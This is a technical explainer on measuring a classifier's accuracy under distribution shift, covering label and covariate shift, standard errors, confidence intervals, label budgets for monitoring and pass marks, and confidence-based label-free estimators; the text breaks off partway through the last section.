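# Measuring accuracy under distribution shift with a small labelled sample: how many examples are needed and when they repay their cost

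## Why a model's accuracy on new data cannot be known without labels

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes, such as a chest X-ray to "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Its accuracy is the share of inputs it assigns correctly. Developers normally measure accuracy on examples that they collected along with the training data, labelled with the right answers and held back from training. The resulting figure applies to data of the same kind. When people use the model at another hospital, or a year later, the inputs may look different and the relationship between inputs and right answers may change, so the old figure can be badly wrong.

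The direct way to measure accuracy on new data is to label a random sample of the inputs and count the correct predictions. But labels cost money and often arrive late. A bank may learn of a fraud only from a later chargeback, and of a loan default only months after lending (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*). Practitioners therefore use substitutes, such as the distance between old and new inputs. These substitutes are weakest when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, and *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, found only two sources that monitored such changes.

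### Source and target

The *source distribution* is the population of examples on which developers trained and first tested a model. The *target distribution* is the population on which someone now wants to know its accuracy. Any difference between the two is a *distribution shift*. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a clinic that trains a pneumonia detector in August on the previous year's X-rays, 0.1% of which come from patients with the disease. For several months the detector flags about 0.1% of patients, but in January it flags 5%. The model has not changed, so the X-rays must have changed. Here the August data are the source and the January patients are the target. The clinic cannot tell from the jump to 5% whether the detector is still accurate.

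Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs $x$ changes, but the probability of each true class $y$ given the input, $p(y|x)$, stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then applied to cartoons, where a drawn cat still has the label "cat". Under *label shift*, the proportion of each class changes, but the distribution of inputs within each class, $p(x|y)$, stays the same. During a pneumonia outbreak, for example, more patients have the disease, but it looks the same on their X-rays as it did before.

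These assumptions conflict more often than they seem to. Suppose the only input is whether the patient coughs. In an outbreak, a cough becomes stronger evidence of pneumonia, so $p(y|x)$ rises, which the covariate shift assumption rules out. Both assumptions can also fail. The meaning of a class can change (*concept shift*), and Chen, Zaharia and Zou note in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* that inputs and labels often shift together in real data.

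### Accuracy, and the error in an estimate of it

Take a target test set of 10,000 X-rays, of which the model classifies 8,000 correctly. Its *full-test accuracy* is 80%, and only someone who labels all 10,000 can know that. (In a report for NIST, the US standards agency, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separate accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar ones. Full-test accuracy concerns the fixed set. With 10,000 random examples the two rarely differ by a full percentage point.)

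A *labelled target sample* consists of $n$ examples that someone draws from the target data and labels: say 100 of the X-rays, of which the model gets 83 right. The estimate is then 83%, three points too high. Errors of this sort have two components:

- *Bias* is the error that remains after averaging over all the samples one could have drawn. If the 100 X-rays all come from a day clinic with easy cases, the estimate tends to be too high, and adding more X-rays from the same clinic does not help.
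- *Variance* is the scatter among samples drawn in the same way, computed as the average squared distance from their mean. One random hundred gives 83%, another 78%.

The *standard error* is the square root of the variance, and it measures the typical size of the random part of the error. For a true accuracy $p$ and $n$ random draws, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 80% accuracy and 100 labels, it is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/100} = 0.04$, or 4 percentage points.

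*Mean absolute error* is the average distance between estimate and truth, ignoring the sign. For example, errors of +3, −2 and +4 points give a mean absolute error of 3. Bias and variance both add to it, so it suits comparisons between methods that fail in different ways. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) use it in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* to score *label-free estimators*, which are methods that predict target accuracy from unlabelled target inputs.

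### Estimating one model and choosing among several

People use a labelled target sample both to estimate a model's accuracy and to choose between models. Suppose models A and B are run on the same 100 labelled examples. Both are right on 78, only A is right on 6, only B is right on 3, and both are wrong on 13, so A gets 84 right and B gets 81. All 100 labels count towards the estimate of A's accuracy, but the choice between A and B depends only on the 9 examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, because the other 91 affect both scores equally. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this point formally for a system that chooses among several prediction rules, where only the inputs on which two candidates disagree contribute to the variance of the comparison.

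The error in an accuracy estimate is its distance from the true accuracy, whereas the error in choosing a model is the *selection gap*, the accuracy lost by deploying the selected model instead of the best candidate. When two models are nearly equal, ranking them may take thousands of labels, but ranking them wrongly loses almost no accuracy.

Some evidence suggests that model rankings hold up better under distribution shift than accuracy figures do. According to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the ranking of image models on ImageNet carries over to many other datasets, while accuracies fail to carry over even between similar ones. Skipping the labels for that reason would still be risky. Zhang and colleagues tested an adjustment to an image classifier that worked well when the images arrived in mixed order. When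 the images arrived grouped by class, the adjusted model's accuracy fell to 22.58%, compared with 50.88% for the unadjusted model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argue more generally, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, that selecting a model is itself a learning problem and requires assumptions about how the test data relate to the training data.

### Two things called an oracle

Researchers who compare methods under distribution shift often report an "oracle" result, meaning that they used target labels to pick the model, but the number of labels varies a lot. Salvador, Fatras and colleagues (2022), in *A Reproducible and Realistic Evaluation of Partial Domain Adaptation Methods*, reserve the name ORACLE for accuracy on all the target examples and list the use of 100 random labelled ones as a separate strategy, 100-RND. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation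 of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, use the same two strategies. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz define an oracle as a labelled validation set holding 20% of the test domain, which each algorithm may query 20 times.

A *full-label oracle* uses all the target labels, while a *small-sample oracle* uses accuracy on a labelled sample of the target data. The full-label oracle serves as an upper bound in research papers, since anyone who had all the labels would not need to estimate accuracy. Anyone with a modest labelling budget can use a small-sample oracle. Confusing the two makes published methods look better than they are. All six methods that Salvador and colleagues re-examined had used the full-label oracle at some stage of model selection, on a task that officially supplies no target labels. Salvador and colleagues defend the small-sample version as realistic, because a company is unlikely to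 deploy a model without an estimate of its performance, and that estimate requires target labels.

### The same data, different accuracies

Labels are needed because a model's accuracy can change while its inputs stay the same. The *Dive into Deep Learning* chapter gives an extreme example: the inputs are unchanged, but all cats now count as dogs and all dogs as cats. A model with 80% accuracy drops to 20%, yet no statistic computed from the inputs changes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a check of this kind in two domains, in which every substitute measure showed a change of exactly zero, as expected when the inputs are unchanged.

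A wholesale swap is far-fetched, but a more troublesome case arises when the inputs visibly change and the analyst has a reasonable assumption to work from. Suppose the input $x$ is a single test result, and the model predicts "ill" if the test is positive ($x=1$) and "healthy" otherwise. In the source data, half the patients are ill. The test is positive for 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy, so source accuracy is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 80\%$, and 60% of all results are positive. In the target data, 84% of results are positive.

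If an analyst assumes label shift, the model still flags 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. It flags 84% of the new patients, so the share $q$ who are ill satisfies $0.9q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.84$, which gives $q = 0.9$. Accuracy is then $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 88\%$. Lipton and colleagues use the same method for many classes by solving a system of linear equations.

A colleague who assumes covariate shift instead takes the probability of illness given each test result to be the same as in the source. There, 75% of the positives were ill (0.45 out of 0.60) and 87.5% of the negatives were healthy (0.35 out of 0.40). In the new data, 84% of results are positive and 16% are negative, so under this assumption accuracy is $0.84 \times 0.75 + 0.16 \times 0.875 = 77\%$.

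| Test result and true state | Source | Target under label shift | Target under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, ill (correct) | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Positive, healthy (wrong) | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Negative, ill (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Negative, healthy (correct) | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Share of positive results | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 88% | 77% |

One analyst reports that the model has improved by eight points, and the other that it has worsened by three. Both used the same labelled source data and the same unlabelled target data, and both calculated correctly. More unlabelled data would not show which analyst is right. A million more test results would estimate the 84% to within about a tenth of a point, but both columns of the table would still be consistent with the data.

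Unlabelled data can sometimes refute an assumption but cannot confirm one. If 95% of the target results had been positive, label shift would have required $q$ to exceed 1, and the analyst could have ruled it out. Accuracies other than 77% and 88% are also possible. If $a$ is the share of positive results that are right and $b$ the share of negative results that are right, accuracy equals $0.84a + 0.16b$. The unlabelled data determine the 0.84 and the 0.16 but not $a$ or $b$, so without an assumption, accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%.

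Garg and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose we know the source distribution completely, including labels, and the target distribution of inputs exactly. If we assume nothing about the classifier, its target accuracy is determined if and only if this knowledge and our assumptions about the shift leave only one possible $p(y|x)$ in the target. If there is only one, we can calculate the accuracy from it and the input distribution. If two are possible, we can build a classifier whose accuracy differs between them. It predicts class 0 wherever the first version makes class 1 more likely than the second does, and class 1 wherever the first makes class 1 less likely. On every input where the versions differ, this classifier is less likely to be correct under the first, so its overall accuracy is lower under the first.

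The proof constructs a classifier for its purpose, but a particular model can have the same accuracy under covariate shift and label shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two bell-shaped classes and state that in this case the two shifts give different errors for every classifier. That claim is too strong, because one term at the end of their derivation has the wrong sign, and the two terms can cancel once it is corrected. In the medical example they cancel if the test is right for 80% of the ill and 80% of the healthy, since accuracy then stays at 80% under either assumption. The sign mistake does not affect the theorem. Concept shift could still change the accuracy of such a model, and an analyst cannot check for it without target labels.

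Earlier theorems by Ben-David and colleagues, reviewed in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), concern *learning* a good classifier for the target. They show, for instance, that covariate shift plus a small distance between the two input distributions is not enough for success. Garg and colleagues add that *measuring* the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is as hard, in this sense, as finding the best one. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), Han, Qu and colleagues also use two targets with identical observable data, but for models that return a set of plausible classes. They note that the argument does not rule out label-free guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or any other stated link between source and target, and the same is true for accuracy. A label-free estimator can therefore work very well, but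 its user relies on a link that the available data cannot verify.

Leest and colleagues illustrate how much the link matters in practice with a model that predicted which customers of a music service would leave. They estimated the model's F1-score (a measure of performance between 0 and 1) by reweighting old labelled customers to match the new inputs, which assumes covariate shift. When customers really had become less active, the estimate was off by 0.01. When a simulated database fault set the activity of a random half of them to zero, the estimate was off by 0.16, a larger error than the 0.09 that came from assuming nothing had changed.

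### What the sample needs instead

The two analysts could test their claims with correct diagnoses for 100 random target patients. The simplest rule is to count the model's correct predictions and choose label shift if there are at least 83. If accuracy is really 88%, the count falls below 83 about 5% of the time. If it is really 77%, the count reaches 83 about 9% of the time. The rule is therefore right in roughly 93 cases out of 100. Counting the ill patients works better, because label shift implies that 90% of the target patients are ill and covariate shift implies that 65% are. A rule that chooses label shift when at least 80 of the 100 are ill is wrong less than once in a thousand times, whichever shift occurred.

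Both rules assume that one of the two analysts is right, but the plain estimate does not. The chance that the model correctly classifies a random draw from the target is the target accuracy, so the share of correct predictions in the sample is right on average for any $p(y|x)$. If the true accuracy is 60%, the estimate will centre on 60% even if both analysts expected something else. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) makes the same distinction for automatic alarms, between a monitor with labels, which can guarantee its false-alarm rate without assumptions, and one without labels, which has to assume that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

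A labelled sample can measure accuracy without assumptions about the shift, provided that the examples are drawn at random from the target and the labels are correct under the target's current definition of each class. Evaluators have some control over these two conditions, and more than they have over the shift, but both can fail in ways that a larger sample does not fix. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for how unrepresentative sampling affects a choice between two models. Suppose model A is 2 points more accurate than model B, sampling bias shifts the measured difference by 5 points in B's favour, and exactly one of the models is right on about 9% of examples. The evaluator then picks the worse model about 84% of the time with 100 labels and about 98% of the time with 400.

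## How the error shrinks as more examples are labelled

When an evaluator draws examples at random and labels them correctly, the only error left in the accuracy estimate comes from which examples happened to be drawn. Its typical size is the standard error from the previous section, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.

### The standard error and the square root of n

Score each labelled example 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it gets it wrong. If the true accuracy is $p$, a random example scores 1 with probability $p$, so the average score is also $p$. A score of 1 lies $1-p$ away from that average and a score of 0 lies $p$ away, so the variance of a single score is

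$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The variances of independent draws add up, so the total of $n$ scores has variance $np(1-p)$. The estimated accuracy is this total divided by $n$, and dividing a quantity by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$. That leaves $p(1-p)/n$, whose square root is the standard error. In percentage points:

| Labels | True accuracy 50% | True accuracy 70% | True accuracy 90% |
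|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.0 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The standard error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labelled examples, so halving it takes four times as many labels. At 70% accuracy, 25 labels give a standard error of about 9 percentage points, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 labels reduces it by only about 1 point.

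The possible estimates form a bell curve around the true accuracy unless the sample is very small or the accuracy is close to 0 or 100%. About 68% of them fall within one standard error of the true accuracy and 95% within 1.96. The mean absolute error is about 0.8 standard errors (exactly $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ for a bell curve), so 100 labels at 70% accuracy give a mean absolute error of about 3.7 percentage points.

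To plan a sample, choose a margin $d$ and require that $z$ standard errors equal it, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

At 70% accuracy, a margin of ±5 points requires 323 labels and a margin of ±1 point requires about 8,100. The formula depends on $p$, the accuracy the evaluator wants to measure. A rough guess is usually good enough, and $p = 0.5$ is always safe because it maximizes $p(1-p)$. With that choice, a margin of ±1 point requires about 9,600 labels.

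### Sampling from a finite test set

The derivation treats the draws as independent, as if the target data were endless. But full-test accuracy belongs to a finite set of $N$ examples, and nobody labels the same one twice. Once all $N$ have labels there is no error left, which the formula above misses. For $n$ examples drawn without repetition, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\times\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}.$$

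Suppose a hospital labels 100 of its 500 X-rays and the model's accuracy is 70%. The second factor, the *finite-population correction*, is $\sqrt{400/499} = 0.895$, which cuts the standard error from 4.6 to 4.1 points. With 100 labels out of 10,000, the factor is 0.995 and makes no practical difference.

The correction matters more when the evaluator wants high precision. If the uncorrected formula gives $n_0$ labels, the corrected number is $n_0/(1 + (n_0-1)/N)$. For ±1 point on a test set of 10,000, the correction reduces the number of labels needed from 8,100 to about 4,470.

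Measurements on real benchmarks fit the corrected formula closely. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports how well a random subset of a benchmark reproduces a model's score on the whole benchmark. On 44 text benchmarks, the mean absolute error was 4.60 points with 5% of the items, 2.11 with 20% and 1.05 with 50%. Going from 20% to 50% multiplies the number of items by 2.5, so the square root rule alone predicts that the error will fall from 2.11 to 1.33, while the corrected formula predicts 1.06. If a fraction $f$ of the items is kept, the corrected formula predicts an error proportional to $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$. The paper gives errors for six fractions from 2% to 50%, and dividing each error by this quantity yields 1.05 to 1.06 points.

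Ling and colleagues also point out that testing more models on the same subset does not average out the error from an unrepresentative subset. Models tend to fail on the same items, so an unusually hard subset lowers all their scores. If the scores of any two models have a correlation of 0.5 across items, then by their formula the standard error of ten models' average error is 74% of that for one model, compared with 32% if the models failed independently.

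The finite-population correction does not apply when estimating accuracy on future patients of the same kind. Even the model's score on all 500 X-rays has a standard error of 2.0 points as an estimate of that accuracy. The choice of population can change a conclusion. In its analysis of GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST notes that two language models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population of similar questions.

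### Intervals for small samples and high accuracies

If a model predicts 24 out of 25 examples correctly, its estimated accuracy is 96%. But a model with a true accuracy of 85% would get at least 24 right about 9% of the time, so the estimate needs a range around it. A *95% confidence interval* is a range computed by a method that captures the true accuracy in 95% of samples. A method's *coverage* is the percentage it achieves in practice, and for small samples the coverage of some popular methods is well below 95%.

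The *Wald interval* is the one in most textbooks. It takes the observed accuracy $\hat p$, puts it into the standard error formula, and goes 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}.$$

The *Wilson interval* does not assume that the observed accuracy gives the right standard error. It considers each possible true accuracy $p$ in turn, computes the standard error for that $p$, and keeps $p$ if the observed accuracy lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the two end points gives

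$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

Since $z^2$ is about 4, the middle of this interval is roughly the sample's accuracy after adding two correct and two wrong predictions. The *Agresti–Coull interval* is a shortcut that adds those four predictions and then applies the Wald formula.

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. It contains every $p$ that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a count as high as the observed one or higher, and at least a 2.5% chance of a count as low or lower. Its coverage never drops below 95%, but it is usually wider than necessary.

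| Correct predictions | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 61.0–79.0% | 60.4–78.1% | 60.0–78.8% |
| 95 of 100 | 90.7–99.3% | 88.8–97.8% | 88.7–98.4% |
| 24 of 25 | 88.3–103.7% | 80.5–99.3% | 79.6–99.9% |
| 30 of 30 | 100–100% | 88.6–100% | 88.4–100% |

With 70 correct answers out of 100, the Wald and Wilson intervals differ little. With 24 out of 25, the Wald interval extends past 100%, and its lower end is 8 points higher than Wilson's. If the model makes no errors on 30 examples, the Wald interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the model's accuracy is known to be exactly 100%. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) counts how often language models show certain behaviours in sets of 30 responses. Several of its counts are 0 or 30, so it uses Wilson intervals.

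If the true error rate is $e$, the probability of seeing no errors in $n$ examples is $(1-e)^n$, or about $\exp(-ne)$ when $e$ is small. This probability is 5% when $ne$ is about 3, so an evaluator who finds no errors in $n$ labelled examples can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about $3/n$. That limit is 10% for 30 examples and 3% for 100. The Wilson limits are a little more cautious because they leave 2.5% on each side. For 0 out of 15, *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) gives an upper limit of about 20.4%.

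The Wald interval can miss the true accuracy in most samples when few examples are labelled. If the true accuracy is 98% and 15 examples are labelled, about 74% of samples contain no errors. In all of these, the interval shrinks to the single point 100% and excludes the true accuracy, so its coverage cannot exceed about 26%.

Coverage is less extreme when averaged over many accuracy levels. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated small language-model evaluations with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used twelve accuracy levels, seven of them within 10 points of 0 or 100%, and found lower Wald coverage of 69.1% with 15 examples, 80.3% with 30 and 91.3% with 100. Coverage for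 Wilson intervals stayed between 94.6% and 96.0% at every sample size from 15 to 100. Clopper–Pearson intervals averaged 97.6% coverage and were about a tenth wider than Wilson's. When Arawjo instead drew small samples from real benchmark results, Wald coverage was higher, at 84.9% with 15 examples and 94.9% with 100, probably because fewer of the accuracies were extreme.

Arawjo recommends Wilson intervals for right-or-wrong scores, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson or a simple Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, prefers Agresti–Coull for its simplicity. Any of these is fine. Simulations in all three sources also give evidence against using the plain *bootstrap*, which repeatedly redraws examples from the labelled sample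 and measures how much the estimate varies. If all 30 predictions in the sample are correct, every redraw is also all correct, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, as the Wald interval does.

Bowyer and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a sample size above which the Wald interval is safe to use. The number of errors the model makes on the sample is a better guide than the number of labels. At 99% accuracy, a model makes no errors on even 200 labelled examples about 13% of the time.

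The planning formula from earlier uses the same approximation as the Wald interval, so it underestimates the number of labels needed when accuracy is near 100%. At 95% accuracy it gives 73 labels for a margin of ±5 points, whereas Anglin calculates 93 for an Agresti–Coull interval. At 70% accuracy the two figures are nearly the same, at 323 and 320.

### Where the figure of 20,000 comes from

Some estimates are much larger. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) estimated that measuring an error rate to within 1 point, with 95% confidence, takes nearly 20,000 examples. They wanted to show how little researchers could learn from a realistically small validation set when testing methods that train on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Researchers commonly tested these methods on SVHN, a collection of house-number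 photographs, by training on 1,000 labelled images and tuning the settings on about 7,000 others. Anyone with so few labels for training would not have 7,000 to spare for tuning.

The figure comes from *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how often an average of $n$ independent scores between 0 and 1 can stray from its true mean:

$$P(|\hat p - p| \ge d) \le 2\exp(-2nd^2).$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $n$ gives

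$$n = \frac{\ln 40}{2d^2} = \frac{3.689}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 18{,}400.$$

Hoeffding's inequality gives 18,400 labels, more than twice the 8,100 that the standard error gives at 70% accuracy. The inequality holds for every possible accuracy, so it does not use the smaller variance at accuracies far from 50%. It also holds for every sample size without relying on a bell curve, which raises the number of labels by a further factor of 1.92. At 50% accuracy, only this second factor applies (18,400 labels against 9,600). At 90%, where $p(1-p)$ is 0.09 instead of 0.25, the two together make the Hoeffding figure 5.3 times the standard-error figure.

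The best method that Oliver and colleagues tested on SVHN had an error rate of 5.35%. Measuring that to within ±1 point takes about 1,950 labels, while Hoeffding's inequality gives a number nearly ten times larger. The bound is a poor planning tool for ordinary accuracy, but it is still useful when an evaluator needs a guarantee without knowing anything about the accuracy, or when examples can earn partial credit and the variance is unknown.

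Oliver and colleagues' doubts about small validation sets still hold up. They noted that the calculation might be unrealistic, so they also scored the trained models on ten random, non-overlapping validation sets of each size. They could tell some of the methods apart with 1,000 images, but not with 100. The standard error leads to the same conclusion, because at an error rate of 5.5% it is 2.3 percentage points for a sample of 100, about as large as the whole spread between the five methods (5.35% to 7.62%).

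### Rare classes, balanced accuracy and subgroups

All the numbers so far are for overall accuracy, which uses every label. Many evaluations require a more specific measure, for which $n$ in the formulas is the number of labelled examples in the relevant group.

Suppose a hospital labels 1,000 random X-rays, and 5% of them show pneumonia. The model detects 70% of the ill patients and correctly clears 90% of the healthy ones. Overall accuracy is 89%, with a standard error of 1.0 point. But the detection rate (the *recall* for the ill class) rests on only 50 patients, so its standard error is 6.5 points. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the recalls of all classes, here $(70 + 90)/2 = 80\%$. The variance of an average of two independent estimates is a quarter of the sum of their variances, which gives

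$$\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{50} + \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{950}} = 0.033,$$

or 3.3 points. Nearly all of it comes from the 50 ill patients. To measure balanced accuracy as precisely as overall accuracy, the hospital would need about 11,000 random X-rays instead of 1,000. If the classes were equally common, the two measures would be about equally easy to estimate.

Anglin calculates that measuring a recall of 90% to within ±5 points at 95% confidence takes 138 to 145 true members of the class, depending on the type of interval. If a quarter of the examples belong to the class, the evaluator needs to label about 550 to 580 examples. In the August X-rays from the previous section, only 0.1% of patients had pneumonia, so the evaluator would need about 140,000 random labels. A small random sample may miss a rare class altogether. If 1% of examples belong to the class, a random sample of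 100 will include none of them 37% of the time.

The error in an estimate of *precision*, the share of the model's positive predictions that are right, depends on the number of positive predictions in the sample. Planning is easier here because the evaluator can count those predictions before labelling anything.

The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, not a simple proportion, so neither the standard error formula nor the Wilson interval applies. Bowyer and colleagues add one to each of the four counts (true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives). From these they draw 2,000 plausible sets of underlying proportions, compute F1 for each set, and report the range of the middle 95% of the results. Anglin also adds one to each count but then applies the bootstrap. In simulations with a class that made up 10% of the data, the plain bootstrap rarely reached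 90% coverage with 30 to 100 examples, while the adjusted version almost always had about 95% coverage.

Splitting a labelled sample into subgroups leaves fewer examples for each estimate. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) measures how often language models show a certain fault in their advice, and splits the results by model and type of question into cells of at most 65 or 35 responses. Even when none of 65 responses shows the fault, the true rate could be as high as 5.6%. For the smaller cells, the paper recommends trusting the order of the rates more than their values.

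Someone who compares many subgroups will find large differences by chance. Suppose 500 labels are spread evenly over ten hospitals, and the model's true accuracy is 70% at every one. With 50 labels each, the standard error is 6.5 points. On average, the highest of the ten estimates is about 1.5 standard errors above the true value, and the lowest is about 1.5 below it. The best hospital's estimate will therefore typically be about 80% and the worst about 60%, although the model is equally accurate at both. With a separate 95% interval for each hospital, there is also a 40% chance that at least one interval misses the true value. Extending each interval to 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96 lowers that chance to 5%.

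Labelled examples sometimes come in groups. If an evaluator draws patients and labels all of each patient's X-rays, the formulas overstate how much information the sample contains. Drawing X-rays at random from the full test set avoids this problem, even if some belong to the same patient. For groups of $B$ examples with a correlation $\rho$ between scores in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of about $1 + \rho(B-1)$. Anglin takes this factor from survey research. With 20 patients, 30 X-rays each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 3.9, so the 600 labels give about as much information as 154 independent ones.

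### How many labels for which purpose

An evaluator who only wants to know whether a model has collapsed needs surprisingly few labels. Suppose its accuracy used to be $p_0$ and the evaluator fears that it has dropped to $p_1$. The evaluator sets a threshold between the two and raises an alarm if the sample falls below it. To limit both false alarms and missed collapses to 5%, the threshold must lie 1.645 standard errors below $p_0$ and 1.645 above $p_1$. The gap between the two accuracies has to hold both distances, so

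$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2.$$

The same formula works for a pass mark. The evaluator wants a model whose true accuracy is exactly at the mark to pass only 5% of the time, and a model whose true accuracy is higher by a given amount to pass 95% of the time.

| Task | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Detect a fall from 80% to 50% | 25 |
| Detect a fall from 80% to 60% | 54 |
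| Detect a fall from 80% to 70% | 200 |
| Detect a fall from 80% to 75% | 750 |
| Pass mark 80%, true accuracy 90% | 130 |
| Pass mark 80%, true accuracy 85% | 620 |
| Pass mark 80%, true accuracy 82% | 4,200 |

Exact binomial probabilities confirm the first row. With 25 labels and an alarm at 16 or fewer correct, the false-alarm rate is 4.7% and the missed-collapse rate is 5.4%. With 50 labels and an alarm at 33 or fewer, both rates are below 1.5%. About 30 labels would have been enough to detect the collapse of the adjusted image classifier in the previous section, which lost more than half its accuracy on images grouped by class. A team that repeats such a check often should use a stricter threshold, because a false-alarm rate of 4.7% per week gives a 92% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

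When a model is tested against a pass mark, the number of labels needed depends almost entirely on how far the model's true accuracy is from the mark. The evaluator also should not pass every model whose sample score reaches the 80% mark, because with 100 labels a model with a true accuracy of 78% reaches it about 36% of the time. In the row with 130 labels, a model needs a sample score of about 86% to pass.

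Showing that a model meets a high accuracy threshold takes many labels. To show with 95% confidence that accuracy is above 99%, an evaluator needs 299 correct predictions in a row. A model with a true accuracy of 99.5% manages that only 22% of the time, so it would usually fail the test even though it exceeds the threshold. The evaluator can make this failure less likely by labelling a larger sample and allowing a few errors.

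At 70% accuracy, an estimate within ±2 points takes about 2,000 labels, and one within ±1 point takes about 8,100, or fewer if the test set is small enough for the finite-population correction to help. With this many labels, the random error can easily be smaller than the bias from a poor sample or wrong labels. The average squared error equals the bias squared plus the variance. With a bias of 3 points and 70% accuracy, going from 100 to 10,000 labels reduces the typical error (the square root of that sum) only from 5.5 to 3.0 points.

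An overall error figure can also hide such a bias. In *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators*, Zhu, Wu and Xu (2026) tested a method that picks informative examples to label instead of drawing them at random. They used it to estimate the accuracy of a text classifier whose true accuracy was 69.5%. The typical error stayed between 3.4 and 3.6 points as the number of labels rose from 10 to 100. But from about 60 labels onwards the estimates were consistently too high, which didn't show in the typical error because the variance was shrinking.

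Language models that grade answers in place of people can introduce a bias of this kind. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) separates the error in such evaluations into parts, including one that arises when a particular judge scores some systems more leniently than others. Adding test items does not reduce that part of the error, which shrinks only when judges are added.

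## When a labelled sample beats an estimate made without labels

Many methods estimate target accuracy without any target labels. They use a trained model, labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. These cannot determine accuracy on their own, so each method also assumes some link between source and target. The methods still work to some degree, and a practical way to judge them is by how many randomly chosen target examples would have to be labelled to give the same expected error. For most of the average errors published in 2026, fewer than 100 would be enough.

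### How the estimators work

Most label-free estimators use the model's *confidence*, the probability that it assigns to its own top answer. Suppose a classifier has only three levels of confidence:

| | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 98% | 80% | 60% |
| Accuracy on source data | 95% | 65% | 50% |
| Share of source inputs | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of target inputs | 40% | 30% | 30% |

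Source accuracy is $0.6 \times 95 + 0.2 \times 65 + 0.2 \times 50 = 80\%$. The model is highly confident less often on the target data, which suggests that its accuracy has fallen. The estimators differ in how they convert this drop in confidence into an accuracy estimate.

*Average confidence* estimates accuracy by averaging the model's probabilities for its answers over the target inputs, which gives $0.4 \times 98 + 0.3 \times 80 + 0.3 \times 60 = 81.2\%$. This assumes that the model is *calibrated* on the target, meaning that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The model in the table is overconfident even on the source, where its average confidence is 86.8%. Developers usually correct overconfidence with *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. They choose the constant using source data, so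 the correction may not work on the target.

*Difference of confidences* (DoC) uses only the change in average confidence. Average confidence fell by 5.6 points, from 86.8% to 81.2%, so DoC subtracts 5.6 points from the source accuracy and gets 74.4%. This assumes that the model is overconfident by the same amount on the source and target data.

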